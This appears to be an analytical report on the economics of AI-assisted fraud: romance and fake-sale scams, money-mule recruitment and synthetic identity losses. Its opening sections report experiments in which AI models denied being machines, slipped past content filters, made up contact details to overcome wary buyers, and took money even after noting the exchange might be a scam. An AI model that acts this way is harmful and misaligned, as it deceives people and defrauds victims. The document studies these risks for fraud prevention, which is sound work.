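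The trial doesn't show how well an agent holds a stranger's attention, because the researchers asked the volunteers to keep talking. In a real scam, most targets drop out early. Seven days is also short for a fraud that can last months, although a syndicate may need an agent only until a senior member takes over.

Gressel and colleagues also tested whether the AI companies' safeguards would hinder these scams. They had models from three companies pose as people and asked them in 300 separate sessions whether they were machines. The models denied it every time. Content filters from Google, OpenAI and Meta also failed to identify the scams in 250 artificial romance-scam dialogues. One filter flagged 18.8% of the dialogues and the others flagged 2% or less, always for the wrong reason, such as mistaking a friendly joke for harassment. Until the scammer mentions money, the conversation consists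 of kind remarks, so a filter that checks one message at a time has no sign of a scam to detect.

### Ten models and a free patio set

The volunteers gave their trust but no money. In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, published in November 2026, Megan Squire of the security company F-Secure tried a nearly opposite approach, in which the seller asks for money within a few messages and spends almost no time building trust.

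In a common scam on buy-and-sell sites, someone offers an item for free, asks for a delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire had ten current AI models play the seller of some patio furniture. The seller asked for a $70 fee, or $35 in advance and $35 on delivery if the buyer hesitated. Each model held 30 conversations with each of four types of buyer, from trusting to wary, for 1,200 conversations in total. The same model played both seller and buyer in every conversation.

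The buyer paid in advance in 737 conversations, or 61%. In another 188, the seller gave in and agreed to payment on delivery. In 196, the model refused to play the seller or warned the buyer, and in 74 the buyer walked away. The remaining five reached no outcome. Half of the conversations that ended in advance payment were over by the third exchange.

The three more trusting types of buyer paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the model went along with the role. The wary type, who wanted some way of finding the seller again, paid in 21%. Several models overcame this wariness by making up a name or telephone number. One of them gave a made-up number in 16 conversations with the wary buyer, and the buyer paid in all 16.

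Models differed widely in how often they played the seller and took payment. Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. Claude Opus 5.5 usually stayed in the role but arranged for payment on delivery, and took money in advance in only 25. Eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation, and the two that were paid most often took money in 104 and 102 of 120. In 133 conversations, the seller model wrote that the exchange might be a scam and took the money anyway. A scammer needs only one model that complies, so refusals by the others do little to raise his costs.

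The 61% reflects how readily the models played the part and can't predict how many people would pay. Squire designed the buyers to be persuadable and told them they were in a simulation. Some behaved in ways no human buyer would. In 35 conversations, one company's model, playing the buyer, treated a genuine safety warning as an attempt to tamper with its instructions. Squire's classification of the outcomes is more reliable. A human coder who couldn't see the automatic labels agreed with them in 92 of 100 conversations, and a second coder agreed with the first in all 30 that both checked.

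Her most useful result for the economics of fraud is that both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost at most $18.12 in total at November 2026 prices, or about 2.5 cents for each payment. That is a return of 2,800 to one on a $70 fee and 1,400 to one on a $35 fee. A real scammer would pay only for the seller's half.

The conclusion holds even if real people are far harder to persuade. Conversations cost an average of 1.5 cents, whether or not the buyer paid. If only one person in a hundred paid, the scammer would spend $1.51 on conversations for each payment, about 2% of the fee. Under Herley's rule for when pursuing everyone is profitable, a scammer asking for $70 would earn more than the conversations cost as long as more than about one person in 4,600 paid.

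### Is trafficked labour still cheaper?

The insiders who said trafficked labour was cheaper were talking about romance scams, which take far more conversation than selling a patio set. Squire's prices still allow a rough comparison. Her median paid conversation took about three exchanges, so dividing each model's average charge by three gives a price per exchange, from 0.025 cents for the cheapest model to 1.35 cents for the most expensive. To test the filters, Gressel and colleagues wrote artificial romance scams, each with 30 to 50 turns a day. They also say that workers manage dozens of conversations at once.

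The table is based on 50 exchanges a day and 24 conversations, roughly one worker's load. A model has to process the earlier messages each time it replies, so a long relationship costs more per message than a quick sale. The last column allows for this with ten times the price. These are rough upper estimates, since the charges include the buyer's side.

| Model doing one worker's conversations for a day | At Squire's prices | At ten times those prices |
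|---|---|---|
| Cheapest of the ten | $0.30 | $3 |
| Average of the ten | $6 | $60 |
| Dearest of the ten | $16 | $162 |

A worker is cheaper only if the syndicate spends less than this on him each day. Gressel and colleagues give no figure for that cost, but it has to cover food, a bed, guards, the recruiter's fee and payments to the local authorities for protection. All of that is very unlikely to come to less than $3 a day. The insiders' claim may still be right about the most expensive models, but it is probably wrong by now about the cheapest. The cheapest model was also one of the most compliant. It has not been tested on keeping up a false romance for weeks, but it is probably no worse at conversation than the early-2025 models that the volunteers came to trust.

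Trafficked workers may bring in more money than they cost, even apart from the scams they run. Syndicates sell them to each other and charge them for room and board, and Mishra reports that some families had to pay ransoms of tens of thousands of dollars. Software can't replace this income, which could help explain why recruiters are still hiring when a model can hold a conversation for a few cents.

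The comparison also matters less than the insiders implied, because it only helps a syndicate decide whether to replace its workers, and a syndicate can keep them and add agents. If an agent with one worker's load brought in the $350 a day that the USIP group assumes, even the most expensive model at ten times Squire's prices would cost less than half of that. Nobody has shown that agents can earn that much from real victims, but they could still be worth adding if they earned much less.

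Raids may also push syndicates towards software. In February 2025, around 7,000 people came out of compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks. OHCHR says that operations often resume or move after a raid and soon find new recruits, which suggests that syndicates can easily replace lost workers. Lost buildings may be harder to replace. Fortune's *U.N. reports Southeast Asia’s criminal networks are using tech* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes a UNODC analyst who said that raided centres had moved into villas and other properties, where the Cambodian authorities find them harder to reach. Agents could run from a villa, which has no room for 260 people at keyboards.

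### After the victim agrees to pay

Neither experiment moved any money. Squire used fictional payment details and did not create marketplace accounts, post real listings or open payment accounts. She notes that a working scam would need all three. Gressel and colleagues' volunteers installed a free app.

The parts left out, mule accounts and commissions, would cost far more than the conversations. Squire's 737 payments would have totaled $26,000 to $52,000. Each mule account in the Indian network that Andriyanto and colleagues describe moved about $4,500 on average, so the payments would have needed 6 to 12 accounts at that rate. At an illustrative price of $300 each, the accounts would cost about $1,700 to $3,400, roughly 100 to 200 times the bill for all 1,200 conversations. A 10% commission would add $2,600 to $5,200. Cheaper conversations would hardly change the total, as one would expect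 if mule accounts are the limit on fraud.

Smaller payments also mean more victims who might complain. The Indian network averaged about nine complaints per account, but an account would need 64 victims to collect $4,500 in $70 fees, or 129 in $35 fees. Squire's test can't show how soon complaints would close such an account, because her buyers never discovered the theft and had no one to report it to.

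The romance-scam operation would first meet a different obstacle, a shortage of staff for the later stages. If agents took over the work of the 260 people in conversation and found ten times as many victims ready to invest, the syndicate would have to pass them all to the 40 or so people who ran everything else, and only some of those 40 handled victims or laundered money. It could train more specialists or trust agents with the final stage. Squire's models often got money when they asked for it, but they were asking a simulated buyer for $70, and a victim about to send her savings will ask harder questions.

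Even before that stage, the identities behind the profiles cost more than the conversations. Gressel and colleagues found that syndicates often paid $70 to $100 for the identity documents behind a social media or dating profile. That would pay for 4,600 to 6,600 of Squire's conversations. A syndicate can use one profile to approach many people, but must buy another whenever the platform closes one.

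Models can make up identities for free, as the invented telephone numbers show, but they are useful only to a buyer who doesn't check them. Banks usually check when they open an account. Neither study tested whether an agent could pass a bank's checks, or keep an account running without the bank noticing.

The experiments also did not test whether an agent could recruit a mule, but the week-long trial resembles recruitment more than any other step in laundering. Like a deceived mule, the volunteers who installed the app had agreed to a seemingly harmless request from a stranger they had known for a week. Lending a bank account is a bigger favour than trying an app, so the 46% figure does not show how many people would agree to that. But a deceived mule may well be easier to persuade than a scam victim, because the mule expects to be paid and the victim has to give up her savings.

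## Surveys and an advertising experiment on who becomes a mule

A mule recruiter loses people at every step. Most people ignore the approach, a few show interest, and fewer still hand over an account. Some accounts carry money only once, and banks close others. Recruitment thus has five stages: approached, interested, agreed, used and caught. Agents would help a gang most at the stages where it loses people because nobody has time to talk to them. Researchers have estimated how many people reach most of these stages, but their estimates of the share who say yes differ by a factor of about nine.

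### Who gets an offer, and who accepts

Bekkers, Van Houten, Spithoven and Leukfeldt (2023) surveyed more than 3,000 Dutch people aged 16 to 25. Recruiters had approached almost 10% of them, and less than 1% admitted to having been a mule. *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime* (2025) draws on the same survey but counts only the 2,243 people who finished the questionnaire. Of these, 166 (7.4%) had been approached and 11 (0.5%) had given a recruiter their account details, so about 7% of those approached accepted.

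The Dutch survey probably underestimates the acceptance rate. More than 200 students recruited the respondents from people they knew, and some people will not admit to a crime on a form passed on by an acquaintance. The sample also leaned towards the well educated and included only 18 people who were out of work.

*Money mules* (2025), by the Belgian banking federation Febelfin, found that recruiters had approached 7% of people aged 16 to 30, about the same share as in the Netherlands. More than 60% of those approached accepted, which is very different from the Dutch result. Febelfin surveyed 2,149 people of all ages. If young people made up their usual share of the population, the survey included about 500 of them, and the 60% is based on about 35 people.

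A British survey of 1,000 adults is consistent with the Belgian one. It found that 11% had been asked in the past year to help move money that could be linked to crime, and that 7% had done so (Gould, 2025, *Millions of people in the UK are being drawn into bribery*).

| Survey | Approached | Took part | Share of those approached who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch, aged 16–25, ever | 7.4% | 0.5% | 7% |
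| Belgian, aged 16–30, ever | 7% | about 4% | over 60% |
| British adults, past year | 11% | 7% | 64% |
| British, aged 18–40, past year | 22% | 13% | 59% |

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the questions. The Dutch respondents read a description of money mules and were then asked whether they had been one, so anyone who had unsuspectingly lent an account to a friend would have answered no. The British respondents were asked about receiving and transferring money for others, which could include passing on a friend's share of the rent.

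Bank records suggest that the British figure is far too high. According to SecurityBrief UK, 37 banks and payment companies told the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, they had closed 226,957 suspected mule accounts in a year, or about 0.31% of all personal accounts. Seven per cent of British adults is about 3.7 million people, 16 times the number of accounts closed, and although banks surely miss some mules, they are unlikely to miss 15 out of 16.

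Estimates of how many people get an offer depend just as much on wording. A poll of 2,000 adults in Virgin Money's *New research reveals one in five Brits have been approached* found that 21% had, but it also counts requests to take out a loan in someone else's name. Cloud, Brovin and Severyukhin, who work for Sumsub, a company that sells identity checks, report in *How identity fraud is changing in the age of AI* that recruiters had targeted one in four respondents in Asia and the Pacific. A 2024 poll that Jeffreson and colleagues cite probably has the best sample, because the pollsters drew its 2,114 members from randomly chosen British addresses. In that poll, 10% of people who had suffered fraud or cybercrime in the previous year had been asked directly to receive money into their account, compared with 4% of everyone else.

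### Three advertisements on Instagram

Surveys depend on people remembering an offer and admitting how they responded. Bekkers, Moneva and Leukfeldt avoided both problems in *Understanding cybercrime involvement* (2022) by posing as recruiters. They bought Instagram advertisements that offered young people money for the use of their bank cards, and counted the clicks.

The researchers wrote three versions of the advertisement, modelled on what real recruiters post. One promised a few thousand euros, one said that others had done it before, and one claimed that it was legal. Each version ran both in the feed, Instagram's main stream of posts, and in Stories, where posts disappear after a day, making six combinations. Instagram doesn't let advertisers assign individual users at random, so the researchers randomly divided 84 clusters of users, defined by postcode, among the six. The study is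 only a quasi-experiment because Instagram's software still chose which users in each area saw the advertisement.

The advertisements ran for 19 days in December 2021 and another 19 in February 2022, and targeted people aged 18 to 25 in six municipalities. For the first campaign, the researchers set Instagram to reach as many people as possible and show each the advertisement once, and 136 of 55,160 users (0.25%) clicked. For the second, they set it to maximise clicks with no limit on repeats, and 770 of 37,803 users (2.04%) clicked. The highest click rate, 2.93%, was for the promise of thousands of euros shown in Stories, which the paper's abstract rounds to 3%. In both campaigns, the message that others had done it before drew significantly fewer clicks than the other two.

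Users in the second campaign saw the advertisement 4.3 times on average, and each showing was about twice as likely to produce a click as in the first. The doubling probably reflects Instagram's targeting of people likely to click on such advertisements, so the 2.93% describes an audience selected for its interest rather than young people in general. The repeated showings resemble what recruiters do in person. *Cybercrime, money mules and situational crime prevention* (2019) examined 112 statements by mules in Dutch police files, and some of those mules had turned recruiters down before giving in.

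Clicking on the advertisement also doesn't show that someone would agree to become a mule. The link led to a page explaining that the advertisement was part of an awareness campaign, and the researchers didn't ask for bank details. Some people may have clicked out of curiosity, by accident or to find out who was behind it. Those who saw the claim that it was legal may have expected a lawful offer and would have left if asked for their PIN. Bekkers and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell these motives apart, but they infer from the two campaigns together that about 1% of young Instagram users are interested in earning money with their bank cards.

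The first campaign cost €1,684, or €12.38 per click (the paper gives €0.08, which is the number of clicks per euro), and the second cost €4,583, or €5.95 per click. At the second price, each mule would cost about €10 in advertising if 60% of those who clicked went on to hand over an account, as in the Belgian survey. The cost would be €85 at the Dutch 7% and €595 at 1%. Nobody has measured the step from clicking to handing over an account, during which a recruiter has to answer questions and calm doubts.

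### Nine people who did not know

The Home Office study by Jeffreson and colleagues describes that step from the mule's side. The researchers invited 150,000 members of a survey panel and advertised on social media. They kept only people who said they would consider moving money for a fee or something similar. Of the 208 who completed the survey, 99 said they had already done it, on 251 occasions between them. The researchers also interviewed nine former mules, seven women and two men, recruited from 159 initial contacts, and a total of 11 police officers, bank staff and support workers.

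All nine mules interviewed were unwitting. The study excluded anyone under prosecution and offered a donation to charity instead of payment, which suited people who wanted to warn others and probably put off those who had knowingly broken the law. The interviews therefore show how deception works but provide little evidence about mules who do it for the money.

Most of the deceptions were simple. A legal adviser whom the researchers call Andrea moved £300,000 through her account for a colleague who said he had trouble with his bank, and she turned down his offer of payment. Claire, who had several part-time jobs and two children to support, made two or three transfers of about £15,000 each while a friend of a friend guided her over the phone. Linda thought she had found work as a translator. She had a telephone interview, a contract and real articles to translate, and she passed on what looked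 like clients' payments. Harry, who had left school without qualifications, answered a post by a rapper he had followed for years, opened a new account and gave a stranger access to it.

None of the nine knew the term "money muling" when they started. They had considered whether they might lose money or come to harm, but had hardly thought about whether muling was legal. Most British people seem no better informed. In a poll of 2,233 people, 18% recognised all three descriptions of muling as illegal, and only 12% of those aged 16 to 24 did. One described a woman who gives an organisation access to her account for £5,000 plus commission, which 36% thought was legal and 37% thought was illegal.

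The mules' earnings had little to do with how much they moved. Claire kept £2,000 per transfer, or 13%. Another woman kept £500 of £2,000, Linda's commission was 3%, and Andrea and Harry got nothing. In the wider survey, 32% of respondents had moved money as an unpaid favour. In the earlier cost model, which used a 10% commission, commission mattered more than labour. These cases suggest that commission depends partly on trust, since people charge a friend little or nothing. An agent that could win that kind of trust might therefore save a gang more in commission than in wages.

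The consequences were just as uneven. Claire had none. Andrea's bank froze her account for about a month, which cut her off from her salary. Harry's bank closed his account without saying why, and another bank refused to open one for him. Kathryn, who thought she was working in digital marketing, was persuaded to put in £40,000 of borrowed money and lost it. She expects the damage to her credit record to last six years. Leanne's abusive partner was moving money through her account, and he raped her when she cancelled a payment he had set up. She stopped being a mule by escaping from him.

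### How often mules get caught

According to *Criminals able to trick young people into using debit cards for fraud* (NL Times, 2024), Dutch police say they are virtually certain to find the mule once a victim reports a fraud, because they only have to follow the money. But in the British survey, only 3% of the 99 people who had moved money said they had been arrested or charged, while 13% had lost a bank account and 30% said nothing had happened as a result.

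Both accounts could be right. The police were talking about frauds that victims reported, while some of the 99 had probably done innocent favours or been victims themselves. The researchers acknowledge this, since six of the 41 people they screened for interviews turned out to be fraud victims who had never been mules. Even so, few mules go to court. British police record around 3,000 money-laundering offences a year, according to Gould, about one for every 75 suspected mule accounts that banks close.

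The bank therefore does most of the punishing. It closes the account and can have Cifas, Britain's fraud prevention service, put a marker on the customer's record to warn other banks. This removes the person from the supply of mules for years. It deters others only if they hear about it, and even Harry didn't know what he had done until he saw "misuse of facilities" on his credit report and somebody explained it.

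### What an agent could do for a recruiter

Much of the recruiters' work with the nine mules was conversation. They messaged them every day until the first transfer went through, which left them no time to think. When Kathryn hesitated, her recruiter added her to a WhatsApp group of supposed colleagues who told her not to worry. An autonomous agent could write the messages for all of these colleagues.

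In one case, a gang lost a mule because it lacked this labour. Josh, who had been unemployed for a long time, accepted a job distributing goods. Within a day he had received money and instructions to send it abroad, but no goods. His contact dodged his questions or gave answers that made no sense, and nobody answered the phone. He went to the post office anyway, asked his parents for advice while he was filling in the form, and left without sending the money. An agent would have answered the phone and given consistent answers. The gang might still have lost him, because his parents would have given him the same advice.

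There is little evidence that recruiters already use AI to recruit mules. The Dutch survey and the Instagram advertisements predate ChatGPT. Jeffreson and colleagues, whose survey ran until May 2025, describe cloned websites and staged chat groups but report no AI behind them, though mules would probably not have known if there was any. Cloud and colleagues describe "AI fraud agents" that invent identities and deal with verification systems, but don't mention them recruiting anyone. The nearest experimental evidence is still the week-long trial in which volunteers were more willing to install an app for a machine than for a person.

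Other parts of recruitment don't depend on the kind of labour that software supplies. In 80% of the 251 cases in the British survey, the mule already knew the person who made the request. That person was a relative in 15% of cases, and an agent can't replace a relative. The others were friends and romantic partners, including people the mule knew only online, so an agent could have played some of them, but the survey doesn't show how many.

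Dutch police files also show the value of personal ties. *Recruiting co-offenders for financial cybercrime* (Bekkers, Leukfeldt and Kleemans, 2024) analysed 15 closed investigations. Bekkers says in the Cyber Security Coalition's *Unmasking the offender* that the networks had up to a dozen core suspects and sometimes hundreds of mules, whom recruiters looked for in places such as parks and homeless shelters. A recruiter who knows where a mule lives can threaten him if he keeps the money, which is harder for a chatbot run from abroad. Someone may also have to collect the bank card in person. *The involvement mechanisms of cybercrime* cites earlier work in which recruiters who found mules online were willing to travel long distances to collect account details.

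These obstacles may be shrinking. According to Bekkers's dissertation, *Recruiting money mules* (2025), gangs now also recruit people for their identity cards, which they use to open accounts themselves, often at online banks or cryptocurrency services. The mule then never holds the bank card and has less chance to take the money. Gangs can also open several accounts with one person's identity, as in the Singapore network, where 147 people's identities were used to open 276 accounts.

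### A larger pool, or one that empties faster

If recruiters have reached only 7% to 10% of young people, agents could enlarge the pool of mules by writing to the rest. Among 1,000 young people in the Dutch survey, about 74 had been approached and 5 had agreed. If agents approached all 1,000 and the same 7% agreed, the number of mules would rise from 5 to 66. That is an upper limit, because the people approached were more likely than others to think well of muling, and those approached in person were more likely to be unemployed.

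Scammers could also recruit their targets as mules. In the British random sample, recent victims of fraud or cybercrime were about twice as likely as other people to have seen mule advertisements. A romance scammer can take little money from someone with no savings, but that person still has a bank account, and an agent already talking to them could ask to use it.

The Belgian figures suggest the opposite. Of every 1,000 people aged 16 to 30, about 42 have already accepted an offer, and 140 (14%) say they would give their card and PIN to a stranger. If the 42 are among the 140, agents could recruit about 100 more. After that, the gangs would depend on people turning 16. About 67 people do so each year for every 1,000 in the age group, and 14% of them would be about nine recruits. The existing 42 have had an average of seven or eight years since turning 16 in which to join, so about five or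 six joined each year. On these assumptions, cheap persuasion would bring one large intake, and then fewer than twice as many recruits each year as today.

The pool of 140 can grow, because what people tell a pollster is a poor guide to what they would do after a week of friendly messages, and because anybody can fall into debt. Recruiters can also use a good story to draw in people who would never knowingly lend an account, as they did with Andrea. But each person's account still fails after use, and the faster recruiters work, the sooner they reach people whose accounts are new, nearly empty or already flagged. Cheap persuasion probably both enlarges the pool and empties it faster. Gangs would then gain the most in the first year or two, and banks would see a wave of account closures.

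### Can warnings shrink the pool?

Fewer people might agree to be mules if they knew the risk. Bekkers, Van Houten and colleagues found that young Dutch people underestimated the consequences of muling. Reaching them is cheap, since the first Instagram campaign cost three cents per person reached, but informing them may not be enough. An earlier Febelfin survey found that 14% of young Belgians would lend out their card and PIN, up from about 10% in 2019. In 2025, after more campaigns, the figure was still 14%, although 77% of young people knew that being a mule was illegal. The share might have been higher without the campaigns, but they have not visibly reduced it.

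The content of a warning seems to matter. A British police officer told Jeffreson and colleagues that teenagers are not worried about a criminal record but are horrified to hear that they might not get a contract for the latest phone. Timing may matter more. Six days into the job, Linda read a description of her situation in the researchers' questionnaire, realised what she was doing, and called her bank and the police. Jeffreson and colleagues suggest that banks show warnings in their apps when a customer is about to make an unusual transfer.

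However, a warning has to match the story the mule believes. Kathryn ignored her bank's warning about a risky investment because she thought she had a job. Agents can invent new stories faster than banks can rewrite their warnings, and penalties don't deter people who don't know they are breaking the law. If agents make deception the cheapest way to recruit, more mules will be people like her. These mules are easier to question afterwards, though. Bank staff told the researchers that unwitting mules usually answer the bank's messages and send screenshots of their conversations with the recruiter, while those the staff presume to be knowing mules tend not to reply.

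## Synthetic identity losses and what the estimates count

A gang that has run out of people willing to lend it an account can invent identities instead. An invented person doesn't have to be recruited and can't keep the money or talk to the police. But American lenders offer little credit to people without a credit history, so the gang has to build one before the identity is worth much. Agents could do most of that work. How much a gang would gain depends on how many hours the work takes and how much each identity brings in. Published estimates of yearly losses from synthetic identities range from under $3 billion to $40 billion.

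### From first application to bust-out

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) divides the fraud into five steps. Fraudsters first create an identity, then apply for credit in its name. The lender usually refuses because the credit bureau has no history for that person, but the lender's inquiry causes the bureau to open a file. This nearly empty, or "thin", file becomes the evidence that the person exists. In the third step, the fraudsters keep applying until a lender approves them. The last two steps are slowly building a good credit record and the bust-out.

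| Stage | Labour | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the identity | Collecting details, preparing documents | Days |
| Applying until a lender approves | Filling in forms, many times over | Weeks |
| Building the record | A few small purchases and repayments a month | Months or years |
| Bust-out | Borrowing up to every limit, collecting goods or cash | Days |
| Use as a mule account instead | Moving money in and out | Until a bank freezes it |

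Only the "months or years" comes from the Federal Reserve, and the shorter times are rough guesses.

Fraudsters can build a synthetic identity's credit history faster by having an established cardholder with a good record add the identity to an account, which usually means finding and paying a real person. ID Analytics, a company that sold fraud detection, estimated that nearly half of synthetic identities benefit from a cardholder's record in this way. Equifax's *Synthetic Identity Fraud* (2025) reports that synthetic identities tend to default six to nine months after opening an account. Many fraudsters may therefore not wait for years, although an identity that defaults on a new account may have held other accounts for longer.

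TransUnion's *Synthetic Identities Gain Power From the Trust Organizations Give Them* points out that fraudsters can also launder money through a synthetic identity. A deposit account depends less on a credit record than a loan does, so a gang that only wants a mule account could skip most of the time spent building one. A carefully tended identity would rarely be worth using this way, because at the 10% commission and $10,000 throughput in the earlier illustrations, a mule account brings in about $1,000, far less than the identity can borrow. An account that its bank hardly watches can bring in much more. At the same commission, the account that received Studco's $558,868.71 would have earned about $56,000.

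### What each estimate covers

The best-known estimate of synthetic identity losses is $6 billion for 2016. It comes from Auriemma Group, a consultancy, though people often credit it to the Federal Reserve, which cited it in a white paper. It covers American lenders' losses, excluding store cards and car loans. Auriemma also estimated that the average unpaid balance was more than $15,000 per case, and that these losses made up as much as 20% of all credit losses that year. At $15,000 each, $6 billion works out to about 400,000 cases.

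TransUnion measures exposure rather than losses, and covers car loans, bank cards, store cards and unsecured personal loans. *TransUnion Research Highlights Power of Public Data* (Financial IT, 2025) put the total at $3.3 billion at the end of 2024. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) now gives $3.1 billion for the same date and $2.6 billion for the end of 2025. *Synthetic identities leave US lenders with $2.4 billion in fraud exposure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports $2.4 billion at the end of June 2026, including $1.5 billion in car loans.

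Datos Insights, a research firm that advises banks, estimates actual losses, but only on unsecured credit such as cards and personal loans. Mitek, which sells identity checks, presents the Datos research in *The Synthetic Identity Crisis* and gives a figure of $2.94 billion for 2025. Biometric Update's *Report finds synthetic identity fraud becoming biggest fraud threat in 2026* gives $1.8 billion for 2020, and CFO Dive reports a projection of more than $3.1 billion for 2026.

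The largest estimates have the least support. Equifax writes that businesses lose $20 billion to $40 billion, and attributes the range to "industry estimates" without naming any. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) gives a figure within that range, more than $35 billion in losses in 2023, and credits it to FiVerity, which runs an anti-fraud platform.

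| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion (Auriemma) | 2016 | Losses | Lenders' credit, without store cards and car loans |
| $3.3 billion, later $3.1 billion (TransUnion) | End of 2024 | Exposure | Car loans, bank cards, store cards, personal loans |
| $2.94 billion (Datos) | 2025 | Losses | Unsecured credit |
| Over $35 billion (FiVerity) | 2023 | Losses | Not stated |
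| $20–40 billion (Equifax) | Not stated | Losses | Not stated |

### Why the estimates disagree

Differences in the products covered explain little of the gap between TransUnion's and Datos's figures. Exposure should be larger than losses, but TransUnion's figure for unsecured exposure was about $1.0 billion at the end of 2025, a third of what Datos says lenders lost on unsecured credit that year.

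The TransUnion and Datos estimates could both be right if synthetic identities turned over quickly, because TransUnion measures the credit open at one moment and Datos totals a full year. That credit would have to turn over about three times a year, with each account going bad after roughly four months. Equifax's figure of six to nine months is longer than that, and the earlier TransUnion finding that lenders had written off less than 30% of likely synthetic accounts points to even slower turnover. More probably, the two firms classify identities as synthetic differently. Banking Exchange notes that TransUnion's formula is proprietary, so outsiders can't compare the identities it flags with anyone else's.

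The gap between $6 billion and $35 billion seems to come mostly from different assumptions about the average loss per case. The Federal Reserve's *Data Strategy for Reporting Synthetic Identity Fraud* quotes a FiVerity estimate of $90,000 for the average bust-out, six times Auriemma's $15,000. Dividing $35 billion by $90,000 gives about 390,000 cases, close to Auriemma's count. The estimates are for different years, so the similar counts may be a coincidence.

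A 2013 criminal case gives some idea of the size of a theft. American prosecutors charged 18 people over a ring that had used more than 7,000 synthetic identities to get more than 25,000 credit cards. The ring stole at least $200 million, or about $29,000 per identity and $8,000 per card. Some experts speculated that the true loss was close to $1 billion, or about $143,000 per identity. The documented loss is closer to Auriemma's average than to FiVerity's, but the case was one of the biggest card frauds the Department of Justice had ever prosecuted and probably not typical.

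Lenders' books can't settle the size of synthetic identity losses, because lenders so often record this fraud as bad debt. According to the Federal Reserve's 2019 paper, a lender may decide not to pay for an investigation once an account has defaulted, since the money is already lost. Some banks record the fraud as a credit loss and others as identity theft by a third party, according to a Socure executive in Thomson Reuters. Collectors who chase a person who doesn't exist rarely tell the fraud team, so the lender's credit models treat the application as an ordinary bad risk.

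Miscategorizing synthetic identity fraud makes recorded losses too low and gives estimators room to add almost any correction. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* reports that many experts thought an estimate of $20 billion a year was too low for this reason. But some errors make estimates too high. Socure, a seller of identity checks, concedes that young people, immigrants and people who make little use of banks can look synthetic because they leave few records. When such a customer defaults, a model may count the loss as fraud.

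Most of the estimates come from companies that sell detection. Socure, one of these companies, started from 124 million American households with a bank account and assumed that synthetic identities held 2% of those accounts. It multiplied the resulting 2.48 million accounts by $1,000, the median loss in an impostor scam, to get $2.48 billion. The calculation counts one scam payment for every synthetic account, though nothing shows that each received one. The result is more than the $2.3 billion that consumers reported losing to all impostor scams in the year Socure used. Socure then added $2.4 billion of credit card losses to reach $4.88 billion, a total that applies only if regulators make banks refund the scams.

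Socure's guess is still one of the few attempts to count synthetic identities in deposit accounts, the type of account mules use. Mitek calls synthetic identities the "raw material" of mule networks and other kinds of fraud, but its summary of the Datos report gives no number for mule accounts.

Companies that sell fraud detection don't always publish high estimates. TransUnion sells a model for detecting synthetic identities, yet its total is one of the lowest published and has fallen for a year and a half.

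### Is the fraud growing?

Biometric Update reports growth of roughly 16% a year alongside the Datos figures, but a rise from $1.8 billion to $2.94 billion over five years is only about 10% a year. The $2.4 billion figure that Socure used may explain the difference. It comes from Aite-Novarica (now Datos Insights) and covers credit cards in 2022. If it belongs to the same series, losses grew by about 15% a year until 2022 and by 7% a year after that, which means growth slowed in the years when generative AI became widely available.

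Insurance Journal's *LexisNexis* (2026) points in the opposite direction. LexisNexis Risk Solutions, another seller of fraud detection, found that 11% of frauds in 2025 involved a synthetic identity, eight times as many as in 2024. This is a share of cases worldwide, so many small failed attempts could produce it. The rise may also partly reflect better labelling, as companies learn to recognise a fraud they used to classify as something else.

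Over the same year, TransUnion's estimate of exposure fell by 16%, and car loans accounted for most of the fall. TransUnion suspects that criminals are moving to industries that are less prepared, such as health care, education and telecommunications. Exposure also falls when synthetic identities bust out and lenders write off the accounts, so a lower total isn't always an improvement.

### Eighteen hours of work

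If maintaining one synthetic identity takes an hour a month for 18 months, the labour costs $270 at $15 an hour. The hour a month is an assumption, because none of these estimates measures the work. A typical bust-out yields $15,000 on Auriemma's figures, so an agent that did all this work for free would save 1.8% of that amount.

The saving is larger if the work takes longer, or if many identities fail before they pay out, because the gang has maintained those too.

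| Assumptions, at $15 an hour | Labour per successful bust-out | Share of $15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One hour a month, every identity succeeds | $270 | 1.8% |
| Three hours a month, every identity succeeds | $810 | 5.4% |
| One hour a month, one identity in five succeeds | $1,350 | 9% |
| Three hours a month, one identity in five succeeds | $4,050 | 27% |

Three hours a month per identity is probably too high an estimate. At one hour a month for 18 months, the 7,000 identities in the 2013 case would have taken 126,000 hours, about a third of what 18 people could work in the ring's ten years. At three hours a month, the identities would have taken all of that time, leaving none to create them or collect the money. This is only a rough limit because the ring also had helpers whom prosecutors didn't charge.

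The same ring stole about $20 million a year. Without guessing at hours, if each of the 18 had cost $50,000 a year, replacing them all with software would have saved $900,000 a year, or 4.5% of the takings. Labour was a small expense for this gang long before AI. Labour costs matter most to gangs whose identities usually fail.

### More identities at once

The bigger change is in how many identities one person can manage. At an hour a month per identity, a full-time worker can manage about 160. If the identities' start dates are spread evenly, nine bust out each month and bring in about $133,000. The 2013 ring had nearly 400 identities for each person charged, though not all at the same time.

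The Federal Reserve's *What Is Real?* lists the steps that criminals can automate with generative AI, including creating identities, submitting applications and running transactions at several institutions at once to mature the accounts. TransUnion claims that one person with a form-filling agent can now do what used to take a fraud ring of ten. It gives no example, but the claim is plausible for the paperwork.

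If labour were the only limit, an operator whose agents tended 10,000 identities would take about $100 million a year, and 30 such operators would account for all the losses Datos reports for American lenders in 2025. But good agents are recent, and on the 18-month assumption an identity that an agent began to tend in early 2026 would not bust out until the middle of 2027. Today's loss figures therefore provide little evidence about agents. Exposure would rise earlier, as lenders raised credit limits, but so far it hasn't. If Equifax's figure of six to nine months is more accurate, some effect should already have appeared.

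In *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud*, TransUnion says that a synthetic identity used to need "research, patience, manual upkeep" and that AI has removed that constraint. This is right about research and upkeep, but AI does not shorten the wait when a lender wants to see 18 months of repayments.

If lenders use that wait to unmask 3% of the surviving synthetic identities each month, 58% are left after 18 months, and the average identity yields about $8,700. If lenders unmask 10% a month, 15% are left and the average yield falls to about $2,300. The difference of $6,400 is about 24 times the $270 the agent saves. To take as much money as it would at the 3% rate, the gang would have to start almost four times as many identities.

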